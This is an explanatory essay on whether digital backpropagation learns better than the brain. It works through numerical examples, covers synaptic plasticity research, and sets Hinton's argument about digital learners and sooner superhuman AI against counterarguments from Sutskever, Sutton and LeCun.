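# Whether backpropagation in digital hardware is a better learning algorithm than the brain's

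## How neural networks and brains learn from experience

Engineers use backpropagation to train nearly all large artificial neural networks, including language models. Brains also learn by changing the strength of connections, but neuroscientists have not established what rule governs the changes. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, concluded that digital networks trained with it may be better learners than brains, and this changed his view of how dangerous AI could become. His opponents answer that people learn far more from far less data. Others think both sides are comparing whole systems and then attributing the difference to the learning rule. Understanding the dispute requires knowing what backpropagation computes and what information a synapse in a living brain can use.

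### Weights, loss and gradients

An artificial neural network is a large calculation built from simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after a simple nonlinear adjustment. A weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Its biological counterpart is the strength of a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell, or neuron, acts on the next.

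A new network has more or less random weights and produces nonsense. To improve it, engineers first choose a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient lists, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training slightly lowers the weights with positive entries, because raising them would increase the loss, and slightly raises those with negative entries. Gradient descent repeats this adjustment over many examples, using backpropagation to compute the gradient each time.

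"Learning rule" is the wider term for any procedure that turns experience into weight changes. It doesn't include the architecture (how the units connect), the data or the hardware, which also affect how well a system learns.

### Backpropagation on two weights

Suppose a network has one input x, one middle unit h and one output y, where h = w1·x and y = w2·h, so y = w2·w1·x. If x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, the forward pass, which calculates the output from the input, gives h = 0.5 and y = 1. If the target, or correct output, is 2 and the loss is ½(y − target)², then the loss is 0.5.

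The backward pass begins at the output. For this loss, the derivative with respect to y is y − target, which is −1. Since y = w2·h, a small change in w2 changes y by h = 0.5 times as much, so the gradient for w2 is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. A small change in h changes y by w2 = 2 times as much, so the derivative of the loss with respect to h is −1 × 2 = −2. Since h = w1·x and x = 1, the gradient for w1 is −2 × 1 = −2. Each weight moves in the opposite direction to its gradient, and both gradients are negative, so both weights rise. With a step size of 0.1, each weight changes by a tenth of the size of its gradient.

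| | Before | Gradient | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.7 |
| w2 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.05 |
| Output y | 1 | | 1.435 |
| Loss | 0.5 | | about 0.16 |

The weight further from the output gets the larger correction because w2 doubles the effect of any change before it. A real network has many layers of thousands of units each, but the arithmetic is the same. Backpropagation multiplies the incoming sensitivity by a local factor, adds the results where several paths meet, and passes the total back.

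### What the backward pass costs

A more obvious way to get a gradient is to nudge each weight and measure how the loss changes. Raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4802, which gives an estimated gradient of −1.98, close to the true −2. But each weight needs its own nudge, so n weights take n + 1 runs of the network, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work in mathematical optimisation, points out. A network with a billion weights would need a billion and one runs to take a single step. The method is also never quite accurate, because a large nudge approximates badly (0.1 would have given −1.8) and a tiny one runs into rounding error.

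Backpropagation avoids this because the gradients for different weights share most of their calculation. In the example, both gradients used the −1 at the output, which the procedure computed once. In a deep network, the sensitivity at a given unit already accounts for everything between that unit and the loss, so the procedure can reuse it for earlier weights. Each elementary operation in the forward pass has a counterpart in the backward pass that takes a small, fixed amount of work. For instance, the forward multiplication y = w2·h leads to two multiplications in the backward pass, one for w2 and one for h. Computing the whole gradient therefore takes a small multiple of the work of the forward pass, regardless of the number of weights.

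*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of the general technique to which backpropagation belongs, gives a guaranteed ceiling of six times the computation needed to evaluate the function, and a typical value of two to three times. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives about four to five times. The 2015 survey also reports timings on a standard test function from physics. Nudging each variable took about 7 times as long as evaluating the function with 8 variables, and about 29 times as long with 50. The backward method took roughly twice as long as evaluating the function in both cases. Another textbook, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), calls the underlying theorem "astonishing", which seems fair. The result depends on the loss being one number; a network with many separate quantities to differentiate would need a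 backward pass for each.

Backpropagation saves computation but uses more memory. The gradient for w2 used h = 0.5, a value from the forward pass, so the machine had to store that value until the backward pass reached it. In the worst case, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations in the forward pass. Engineers can store fewer values and recompute the rest when needed, which saves memory but takes longer. Digital computers can easily do either, but it is much less clear that a brain could.

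### What neuroscientists know about synapses

The oldest idea about learning in brains is the psychologist Donald Hebb's postulate, usually summarized as "cells that fire together wire together." Experiments on slices of hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, gave it the first direct support by showing that a synapse grew stronger when activity on its two sides coincided. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* describes the later findings that the relative timing of the two cells' spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) matters, and then that calcium flowing into the receiving cell probably matters more than timing itself. According to one influential hypothesis, a moderate, prolonged inflow weakens the synapse and a large, brief one strengthens it.

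Not all synaptic change fits the slogan "cells that fire together wire together". *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes hippocampal synapses that grow stronger after a single prolonged electrical event in the receiving cell's dendrites, the branches on which most synapses sit. The input and the event can be seconds apart, in either order, and need not be repeated. Different rules can also apply within a single neuron. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed individual synapses in mice as the animals learned. Synapses on the upper (apical) dendrites strengthened when neighbouring synapses were active at the same moment, while those on the lower (basal) dendrites strengthened when the cell itself fired. Blocking the cell's firing reduced strengthening on the basal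 dendrites but did not affect the apical ones. The brain may well use several learning algorithms, which matters when comparing it with backpropagation.

A rule that uses only the activity at the synapse can increase the network's error because it doesn't take the target into account. In its simplest form, Hebb's rule changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides. In the two-weight network, that product is 0.5 at both weights, so with a step of 0.1 both would rise by 0.05 and the output would go from 1 to about 1.13. This helps if the target is 2. But if the target were 0.5, the rule would make the same changes, and the loss would grow from 0.125 to about 0.2. Networks with Hebbian rules can still store and recall patterns or pick out the main directions of variation in their inputs, as *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez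 and colleagues, 2026) recounts, but these abilities remain limited compared with those of modern deep networks.

Brains also have chemical signals that indicate success or failure, the best known of which is dopamine. A long-standing proposal, summarised by Etter (2025) in *The brain as a blueprint*, is that dopamine release encodes the difference between predicted and actual reward. A synapse could then change only when local activity coincides with such a signal, and models built on this principle can learn tasks that plain Hebbian models cannot. But these chemicals spread by diffusion, so they act slowly and reach many cells at once. As MIT neuroscientist Mark Harnett says in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". If a mistake came from one cell firing too much and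 another too little, that signal would not distinguish between them.

The credit assignment problem is to find which connections deep in a network caused an error or a success. Backpropagation solves it for artificial networks, but nobody knows how it is solved in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain where much of perception and planning takes place.

The most direct evidence so far for individual error signals comes from Harnett's laboratory. These signals are hard to look for because experimenters normally don't know whether a given neuron should be more or less active. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) chose this themselves. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and let the difference in the groups' activity rotate a striped pattern on a screen.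 The mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle, so activity in one group reduced the error and activity in the other increased it. In all six mice, signals in the outer dendrites were relatively strong in the helpful group and relatively weak in the other while the error was falling, and the reverse while it was rising. A broadcast signal should have affected both groups alike. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that dampen the dendrites, the signals vanished and the mice learned less well.

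This is good evidence that cortical neurons receive signals fitted to their own role in a task, but weaker evidence that these signals do what a gradient does. The signals tracked how fast the error was changing, whereas classical backpropagation sends back the error itself. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals guide changes in synapses or are only part of the brain's moment-to-moment processing. Dampening whole dendrites could also disrupt functions other than learning. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, a study of mice learning to correct the aim of their licks, likewise treats the nature of the credit calculations in these dendrites as unclear.

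### Why the cortex probably does not run backpropagation as written

Most neuroscientists doubt that the cortex literally carries out backpropagation, and the two-weight example shows most of the reasons. The gradient for w1 depended on w2. If w2 had been −2, w1 would have had to move the other way. Synapses generally transmit in one direction, so the error would have to return through a separate set of connections whose strengths matched the forward ones, and anatomists have not found such a precise match. Von Hünerbein and colleagues call this nonlocality in space. They also describe a nonlocality in time, because the error exists only after activity has crossed the whole network. By then the neurons may be responding to something else, but backpropagation needs the old activity (the h = 0.5) to survive until the error arrives. The problem is worse for tasks that unfold over time, because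 the standard method replays the whole sequence in reverse. Backpropagation also alternates between forward and backward phases and updates all the weights together. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) states the common view that learning in brains is instead local and continuous.

Critics, including Francis Crick, were making such points by 1989. These objections are evidence against the brain using backpropagation literally, but the cortex could still compute something close to a gradient by other means, and theorists have proposed several brain-like rules for doing so.

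### Four meanings of "better"

People who ask whether backpropagation is better than the brain's method often mean different things by "better." They may mean data efficiency (the performance a learner gains from a given amount of experience), knowledge per connection (how much knowledge a system stores relative to its number of weights or synapses), energy efficiency (performance per joule), or scalability (whether a method keeps working as networks become very large).

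Scardecchia (2025) writes in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* that biological networks tend to need much less energy and fewer samples than artificial ones. On scale, the evidence from artificial networks favours backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, surveyed a wide range of network types and found that the largest working systems still rely on gradients or close relatives of them. But the brain is also a very large network, and it learns by some other rule or by an unknown version of backpropagation, so the survey's ranking covers only the rules that engineers have tried, not the brain's.

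In a toy example, two learners have to predict the fares of a taxi company that charges 3 euros per kilometre. The first has a single weight, which it multiplies by the distance. The second has a table of 100 cells, one for each whole number of kilometres up to 100, and copies every fare it sees into the matching cell. After one ride of 5 km for 15 euros, the first learner can set its weight to 3 and price any trip, while the second can price only 5 km trips. The second needs 100 different rides and 100 stored numbers to match the first over that range, so it requires far more experience and holds far less knowledge per connection.

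If the company switches to an irregular price list, the first learner can't fit it with a single weight, however many rides it trains on. The table still needs 100 rides, but it then has the correct price for every distance, and a larger table would handle a longer list.

Two learners that use the same rule can spend different amounts of energy on the same experience. In the two-weight network, one step on the single example reduced the loss from 0.5 to about 0.16. Three steps on that example would reduce it to about 0.01, with no more experience but roughly three times the computation.

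## Hinton's argument that digital backpropagation is the better learner

For about fifty years, Hinton believed that the brain was the better learner, and therefore that making a network more like the brain should improve it. He gave up this view in early 2023, while thinking about how to build computers that use less energy.

### The belief he gave up

Hinton's interest in neural networks began with the brain. He told WNYC Studios, in *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, that a friend's enthusiasm for holograms led him to the idea that the brain spreads each memory over many neurons. When he started out, most AI researchers modelled intelligence on logic. He recalled in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that they thought a network that began with random connection strengths could never learn anything complicated.

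They were wrong, and some of the features that made networks work well came from thinking about neurons. Hinton listed several at a panel in October 2023, which MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines recorded and transcribed (CBMM, 2023). Neurons sometimes fail to fire when they should, which suggested dropout, or switching off random units during training. Engineers used to give units a smooth S-shaped response, until two researchers told Hinton that this was a poor model of a neuron. The replacement, which outputs nothing until the input is positive, was a better model and also worked better.

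These borrowings left backpropagation in place. Hinton went further and looked for a rule that could replace it.

### The forward-forward paper

*The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Hinton, 2022) proposed a learning rule with no backward pass. Hinton thought it might model how the cortex learns and offer a way to train very low-power analog hardware. He eventually changed his mind because of the hardware.

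A digital computer stores each number as a string of bits, and multiplying two n-bit numbers takes on the order of n² operations on single bits. An analog circuit uses physics to do the multiplication. The engineer represents a unit's activity by a voltage and a weight by a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through a component. The charge that flows each second equals the voltage times the conductance, so an activity of 0.5 volts and a weight of 2 siemens give 1 coulomb per second. Where several wires meet, the charges add up, which gives the sum of the products.

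Backpropagation is poorly suited to such a circuit because it requires what Hinton called "perfect knowledge of the computation performed in the forward pass", and analog components vary. Suppose the engineer sets the second weight in the two-weight network to 2, but the component actually multiplies by 1.6. The output is then 0.8 and the error −1.2. The true gradient for w1 is −1.2 × 1.6 = −1.92, but an engineer who trusts the setting will compute −1.2 × 2 = −2.4, which is a quarter too large. Ten layers with errors of that size, all in the same direction, would make the computed gradient for the earliest weight about nine times its true size. If a component transforms its input in an unknown way, the engineer can't compute a gradient without first modeling the component.

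For large networks, Hinton rejected the obvious alternative to backpropagation, which is to change the weights or activities at random and keep whatever helps. When millions of weights change at once, the noise from the others hides the effect of any single one, and averaging out that noise requires steps that shrink in proportion to the number of weights.

The forward-forward rule gives every layer its own objective instead. The network makes one forward pass on real data and another on false data, such as a picture of a 7 with the label 3. Each layer has a "goodness", for instance the sum of its squared activities, and learning raises the goodness on real data and lowers it on false data. A layer whose two units have activities 1 and 2 has a goodness of 5. If the threshold is 3, the rule converts the excess of 2 into a probability of about 0.88 that the data are real. If the data are false,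 the rule adjusts the weights to make the units less active. The layer then rescales its activities to a standard length before passing them on, because otherwise the next layer could tell real data from false by the length alone. No error has to travel back through the network, so an unknown component between two layers does not prevent learning.

The rule worked, though not quite as well as backpropagation. On a standard set of small colour photographs, the best forward-forward networks misclassified 41 percent of the test images, while comparable networks trained with backpropagation misclassified 37 to 39 percent and reduced their training error much faster. Hinton tested only small networks, and he expected engineers to keep using backpropagation wherever power consumption was not an issue.

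### Mortal computation

In the same paper, Hinton introduced the idea of mortal computation. Computer scientists normally keep software separate from hardware, so that a program or a set of weights runs the same way on any copy of the machine. Hinton calls the knowledge in such weights immortal because it survives the machine if the weights have been stored. This separation requires precise manufacturing and high power consumption. If engineers gave it up, they could let chips differ and rely on learning to find weights that suit each one. Those weights would be useless on another chip, so the knowledge would die with the hardware. Hinton thought this might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

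A mortal machine could still pass on some of its knowledge through distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of an old one. The new network copies the probability that the old one assigns to each answer, including the wrong ones. For example, the old network might give a handwritten digit a 90 percent chance of being a 7, a 9 percent chance of being a 1 and almost no chance of being an 8. The new network learns that this 7 looks a little like a 1, which it could not have learned from the label "7" alone.

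### The change of mind in early 2023

The brain is a mortal computer in this sense. It runs on little power, no two brains have the same wiring, and what a person knows dies with them unless they have taught it to someone. In 2022 Hinton was willing to accept mortality in exchange for cheap, efficient machines. A few months later he began to think that the digital systems he had hoped to improve on might already be better than the brain. He told the CBMM panel that he had this "epiphany" in the spring while thinking about analog computation and energy use.

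TIME dates the realization to February 2023, while Gardels, the editor of Noema, connects it with the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 that March. Hinton's own account starts from the hardware, although the other half of the comparison must have come from chatbots. He left Google in May and gave a series of interviews, explaining that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

Hinton cited no new experiment for this argument. He reinterpreted a known fact, that backpropagation requires exact knowledge of the forward pass. The 2022 paper describes this requirement as a "serious limitation". On a digital computer the forward pass is known exactly, so the limitation doesn't apply. A brain that can't meet the requirement has to use some other learning rule.

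Hinton said at the panel that digital learning, though better in his view, takes too much energy to have evolved, and that people had to build it. He also suspected that AI had already taken most of the inspiration it could from the brain. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a neuroscientist by training, agreed with much of this. He said he had noticed four or five years earlier that the leading systems were moving away from how the brain works. But he did not call them better learners, and he thought they still lacked good planning, factual reliability and some kinds of memory.

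### The five premises

Hinton made his case in talks and interviews, a piece at a time. Put together, it has five premises:

1. A digital computer performs the forward pass exactly as specified, so backpropagation can obtain correct gradients. This concerns the learning rule, and the hardware that makes the rule usable.
2. Identical copies of a digital model can study different data and pool what they learn. This concerns the hardware.
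3. Learned weights outlive the machine. This also concerns the hardware.
4. Chatbots with about a trillion connections know far more than a person with about 100 trillion, which suggests that they have a better way of getting knowledge into connections. This concerns the outcome of learning, from which Hinton infers something about the method.
5. People appear to need much less data because researchers have compared educated adults with untrained networks. This concerns the outcome too, and how to measure it fairly.

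In the abstract of his November 2023 MIT talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton wrote that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. He already had a reason to think that correct gradients matter. In 2022 he had noted that "fake" gradients, which come from sending the error back through random weights, do surprisingly well on small tasks but scale badly. His comparison covers only known procedures, however, so it leaves out the brain's own rule, which has not yet been found.

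Identical copies of a digital network can pool what they learn by averaging their gradients. Suppose two copies of the two-weight network both have w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2. The first copy gets the familiar example, with input 1 and target 2, and computes gradients of −2 for w1 and −0.5 for w2. The second gets input 2 and target 3, and computes −4 and −1. The averages are −3 and −0.75. With a step size of 0.1, both copies move to w1 = 0.8 and w2 = 2.075, and the loss falls from 0.5 to below 0.06 on both examples, although each copy was given only one of them. Hinton describes the same procedure with thousands of copies and thousands of datasets. People can't do this because their brains differ, so one person's weight changes would be useless in another's brain. They have to teach each other, which Hinton compares to distillation and calls slow and painful.

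Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher on the CBMM panel, accepted this point and listed the exchange of learned parameters among the "unfair advantages" of machines. But this advantage isn't specific to backpropagation, since copies with identical weights could average the changes produced by Hebb's rule just as easily.

**Survival of the weights.** A new machine can load an old one's weights and start where it stopped, whereas every child has to begin again. Reusing weights doesn't make a machine learn any faster. Like pooling, it depends on keeping software separate from hardware, and any learning rule would benefit from it.

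**Knowledge per connection.** Hinton made his best-known statement of this premise in an October 2023 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*. He said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and knew far more than his interviewer did with a hundred trillion. He concluded that they had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

His estimate of the knowledge gap varied widely that year. Fortune (2023) reported in May that he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. MIT Sloan gives the figure as a thousand times, and at the CBMM panel he said about 10,000. If a chatbot has a hundredth of a person's connections and a thousand times the knowledge, it holds 100,000 times as much per connection. The lowest estimate gives at least 10,000 times as much, and the highest gives a million. These estimates look like rough impressions rather than measurements,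 but Hinton's argument depends only on the gap being large.

A harder problem is that Hinton explains the gap in two ways. On *60 Minutes* he attributed it to how knowledge gets into connections, which sounds like a learning rule. In the November abstract he wrote that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than a person because copies share their weight changes. The two explanations are partly compatible, since sharing weight changes helps explain how a model gets through so much text, but it doesn't explain how the results fit into so few connections. Any evidence here for a better learning rule has to come from how much a chatbot knows per connection, rather than from the total amount it knows.

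Hinton's last premise answers the objection that people learn from far fewer examples than digital networks do. At the CBMM panel, he said that researchers had been comparing what an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network can learn from a little data. The undergraduate starts with a rich prior, meaning everything that evolution and earlier learning have supplied. A large language model also has a prior, from its training, and can often learn a new task from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights (in-context learning). Hinton said that when the undergraduate and the language model both face a new task, there is "not nearly so much difference" in data efficiency.

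This modest claim is compatible with the possibility that people are still somewhat more data-efficient than machines. Hinton needs it because a large human advantage would count heavily against his conclusion. But it gives no reason to think that machines are ahead, so the positive case has to come from the other premises.

### How sure he was, and of what

Hinton hedged nearly all of this in 2023. What he was comparing also changed from one occasion to the next.

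| Date | What he thought might be better | His words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4's learning algorithm | maybe a "much better learning algorithm" | Fortune |
| October 2023 | Digital intelligence as a whole | "probably just a better form of intelligence" | CBMM |
| October 2023 | AI systems, at learning | "I think they may be, yes" | CBS News |
| November 2023 | Large-scale digital computation, at acquiring knowledge | "probably far better" | Hinton |

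Only the first row is strictly about a learning rule. The November 2023 claim is the most confident, but it covers the whole system, including the thousands of copies, so it could be true even if backpropagation were no better than whatever learning method the brain uses. Other people's summaries tend to omit these qualifications. Gardels, for instance, describes Hinton's "fundamental claim" as being that digital computation is better optimized than the brain to acquire knowledge and will therefore one day prevail.

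### The step to earlier superhuman AI

Hinton once expected superintelligence, AI smarter than people, to take up to a century. By the time he gave a public lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he thought it could come much sooner, according to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024).

The change follows from his new view of learning. On his old view, AI would fall short of people until researchers worked out more of what the brain does, which could take any amount of time. He now thinks machines already have a learning method that is at least good enough and mainly lack size, which companies know how to increase. TIME estimated in 2023 that AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years if models kept growing at the same rate. In his November abstract, Hinton moved directly from the claim about acquiring knowledge to saying that digital computation "may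 soon be much more intelligent than us".

That step has a gap, because knowing more is not the same as being more intelligent. To link the two, Hinton told the CBMM panel that when he asked GPT-4 what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb, it identified a chain reaction, which he said most people miss. He argued that a system that knows so much more than a person will see analogies that people can't. Hassabis, who was more cautious, agreed that such systems could spot analogies that people miss, but thought they could not yet invent something like the game of Go. He also warned that they could have large holes in what they know. Hassabis's examples are three years old and models have improved greatly since, but his distinction between wide knowledge and other abilities still applies to the argument.

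### What he has said since

Hinton still thinks superhuman AI is near. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (June 2026) reported that he predicted at a New York summit that year that AI would surpass human intelligence within his lifetime. He is 78, so this is much sooner than the century he once thought it might take.

His interviews with the Guardian that autumn concentrated on the dangers. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him in October denying that he had predicted human extinction. He said he was warning of a serious possibility, and compared it to a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The same week, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. In a further interview, dated to 3 November by Sina's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), he talked about a society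 torn apart by inequality and mass unemployment. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, he also said that AI could lead to a wonderful future but that people might have been better off without it.

Hinton's reasons for thinking that digital systems have an advantage seem to have narrowed. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* includes his abstract for a June 2025 talk with the same title as the MIT talk. In it he wrote that language models understand language in much the same way as people do but have "two huge advantages" because they are digital: their knowledge can survive the destruction of the hardware, and copies can share what they learn. He now put the sharing at millions of times more efficient than anything people can manage. (He described it as averaging weights rather than weight changes, but the result is the same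 for copies that start out identical.) *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, an article in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, likewise describes his recent talks as stressing exact copies that pool their knowledge. It objects that chatbots in public use do not learn from their conversations in real time. This fairly corrects the impression that sharing is instant, though companies can still pool gradients during training.

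The Bristol abstract also slightly changes Hinton's explanation of why chatbots know so much. In 2023 he had written that sharing between copies "is why" they can learn thousands of times more than a person. In 2025 he called it "one reason" that they know thousands of times more. That leaves room for a better learning rule as another reason, but he did not name any other reason, and he no longer listed the scaling of backpropagation among the digital advantages. Leaving it out of a short abstract does not amount to retracting it. Still, a machine could have both of the advantages he did list without having a better learning rule than the brain.

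## The argument that the brain is the better learner

Ilya Sutskever, who worked with Hinton on image recognition before co-founding OpenAI, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of language models. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these models "just generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this "a very fundamental thing".

Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun also think that language models learn in the wrong way. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. LeCun built the convolutional neural network, a design that phone cameras and medical scanners still use. Their complaints differ from Sutskever's, and neither researcher puts much of the blame on backpropagation itself.

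Cognitive scientists made a similar case before large language model chatbots existed. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a person who sees one example of an unfamiliar written character can recognize others and draw new ones. In the video game Frostbite, they noted, a neural network needed hundreds of times as much playing time as a human player. A person who knows the game can also switch immediately to a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the network would have to train again. Lake and colleagues attributed these advantages largely to what people bring to a task, including an early grasp of objects and other people's minds and a tendency to build causal models out of reusable parts, rather than to a better rule for changing synapses.

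Since then, people have used it to make three claims: that humans need fewer examples to reach a given level of skill, that what they learn carries over better to new situations, and that they keep learning throughout life. Each could be true without the others, and they have different implications for the brain's learning rule.

### Learning from fewer examples

LeCun's standard example is driving. At a summit in India in February 2026, he granted that AI can pass the bar exam and excel in mathematics olympiads, but said that no self-driving car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful, But AI Still Can't Learn*).

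Sutskever uses the same example, with ten hours instead of 20, and suggests how the teenager does it. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function, a running estimate of how well things are going, provides feedback much earlier. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. In the same way, a teenager can tell almost at once that they are driving badly, without waiting for an instructor. But Sutskever doesn't think this is the whole answer. He told Patel that anything a system can do with a value function it can also do without one, only more slowly.

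If people need fewer examples, something in them makes better use of each one, but it may not be the learning rule. In the earlier taxi example, the one-weight learner needed far fewer rides than the table because it was built to predict fares in proportion to distance. A value function that a teenager has before the first driving lesson would be the same kind of advantage. A better learning rule would also cut the number of examples, so we can't tell from the number alone which explanation is right.

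### Carrying knowledge over to new situations

Sutskever thinks poor generalization is the deeper problem. He asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student but more extreme, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. This would explain why models did so well on tests in 2025 but had less economic effect than would be expected from their scores. He said a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply".

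Sutton blames the training method more directly. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that "gradient descent will not make you generalize well". He argued that gradient descent finds a solution to the training problems, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the method favors one that also works on other problems.

Suppose a learner predicts taxi fares from the distance in kilometres and the time in minutes, with a weight for each. The true fare is 3 euros per kilometre, regardless of time, but every training ride takes one minute per kilometre. Any two weights that add up to 3 therefore predict the training fares correctly. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at 1.5 each. When a traffic jam then makes a 5 km ride last 15 minutes, the learner predicts 30 euros, but the fare is 15.

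Sutton is right that the training loss does not favour a better solution here. But no other learning rule could find the true tariff from those rides alone, because they don't contain enough information to identify it. A person would do better only if they had some reason to expect that distance matters and time does not. So when people generalize better than machines, it shows that they tend to prefer the right solution among those that fit the data. That preference could come from their learning rule, but also from the structure of the brain or from earlier knowledge. Sutton also goes too far in saying that nothing in the algorithm favours good generalization. In this example, gradient descent favoured the solution that splits the credit equally, which could have been correct for another tariff.

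Patel objected that language models once struggled with addition and can now solve olympiad problems that require many different techniques. Sutton replied that nobody knows what the models had seen in training, and that if only one solution fits all the problems, finding it doesn't count as generalization. When Patel said that models were also learning to write better-designed code, Sutton suggested that researchers had adjusted them until they generalized well. His caution about training data is reasonable, but it is hard to see what result could count against these replies. A critic could equally say that people generalize well because evolution kept adjusting them.

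### Learning throughout life

Sutton's main complaint is that language models stop learning once people start using them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and his former student, he said that the model talks to people all day but "the weights never change". He thinks this can't work because the world is much more complex than any one mind, if only because it contains so many other minds. Sutton and Javed call this the big world hypothesis. A new employee becomes useful by learning what the company's clients want and how the company works, and no one could have put all of that into the training data.

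Javed gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, which means replacing something that had been true for their whole lives. Sutskever also puts great weight on this ability. He told Patel that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead, and he imagines a future superintelligence as being like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who can learn any job.

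A chatbot adapts to what its users tell it through in-context learning. Javed accepts that new context changes the model's state, but he thinks a system must also be able to update its weights. He mentioned Cursor as an exception because it retrains its code-completion model on its users' data, but it has to collect data from many users and make one large update. Updating a model on one person's data as the data arrive tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

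This claim bears on the learning rule more directly than the other two, because the damage happens when the weights change. If a brain can learn from one experience at a time without such damage, its way of changing synapses may be better than plain backpropagation in this respect. But the brain could also protect old memories through its architecture, for instance by keeping new ones in a separate region for a while. A company's decision to freeze a model's weights is not by itself evidence against backpropagation.

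Sutton doesn't think engineers need the brain's learning rule. He calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes to cure it with an extended form of backpropagation, which adds new random units during training and gives each weight its own step size.

### From faster learning to a better algorithm

The argument starts from the observation that people learn more from less experience. It depends on the assumption that this advantage isn't explained by inherited structure or by input richer than the comparison counts. The conclusion is that the brain has a better way of turning experience into knowledge, and therefore a better algorithm. "Algorithm" here is broader than "learning rule", since it could include the brain's architecture and what it tries to predict.

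Sutskever is the only one of the three who really argues for the assumption about inheritance. He concedes that people may have an "unbelievable prior" for seeing, hearing and moving, because our ancestors needed to do these things for hundreds of millions of years. This concession weakens LeCun's driving example. Sutskever remembers being excited about cars at five and thinks he could already recognize them well enough to drive, although a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. He allows that evolution might explain this too.

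Sutskever then argued that if people quickly and reliably learn even mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, then they "might have just better machine learning, period". Patel said that models were already better than the average person at both, but asked whether they were also better at learning. Sutskever answered "absolutely", apparently agreeing with Patel that people still learn better, and repeated that people's ability to learn mathematics and coding suggests that they learn well because of something fundamental rather than a complicated prior.

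This is the best version of the argument because it looks for skills that the main rival explanation should fail to explain. It rules out a prior that evolved specifically for coding. But evolution could have supplied more general abilities that coding uses, and a student who starts to code has already spent many years learning other things. Sutskever also weakens his own case later in the same interview, when he says he finds it mysterious how evolution built in a concern for social standing, which no single sense can detect and which the brain has to work out from many clues. If evolution can do that in a way nobody understands, it is hard to be confident that it gave people nothing useful for mathematics.

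Sutskever argues that even a 15-year-old has had only a tiny fraction of the data that goes into a language model, but French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes LeCun as saying that "a four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs", because so much information reaches the child through the eyes. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he argued at the same event that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

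So LeCun can't easily use the inference himself. If the child has had as much data as the machine, then people don't learn more from less, at least over a whole childhood. The teenager's 20 hours look impressive only because they come after 17 years of learning how things move. LeCun's own explanation is that machines learn from the wrong kind of data and are trained to predict the wrong thing. His alternative, JEPA, learns an abstract representation of a video and predicts that, so it can ignore details nobody could predict. This changes the network's task and architecture, but engineers still train it with backpropagation.

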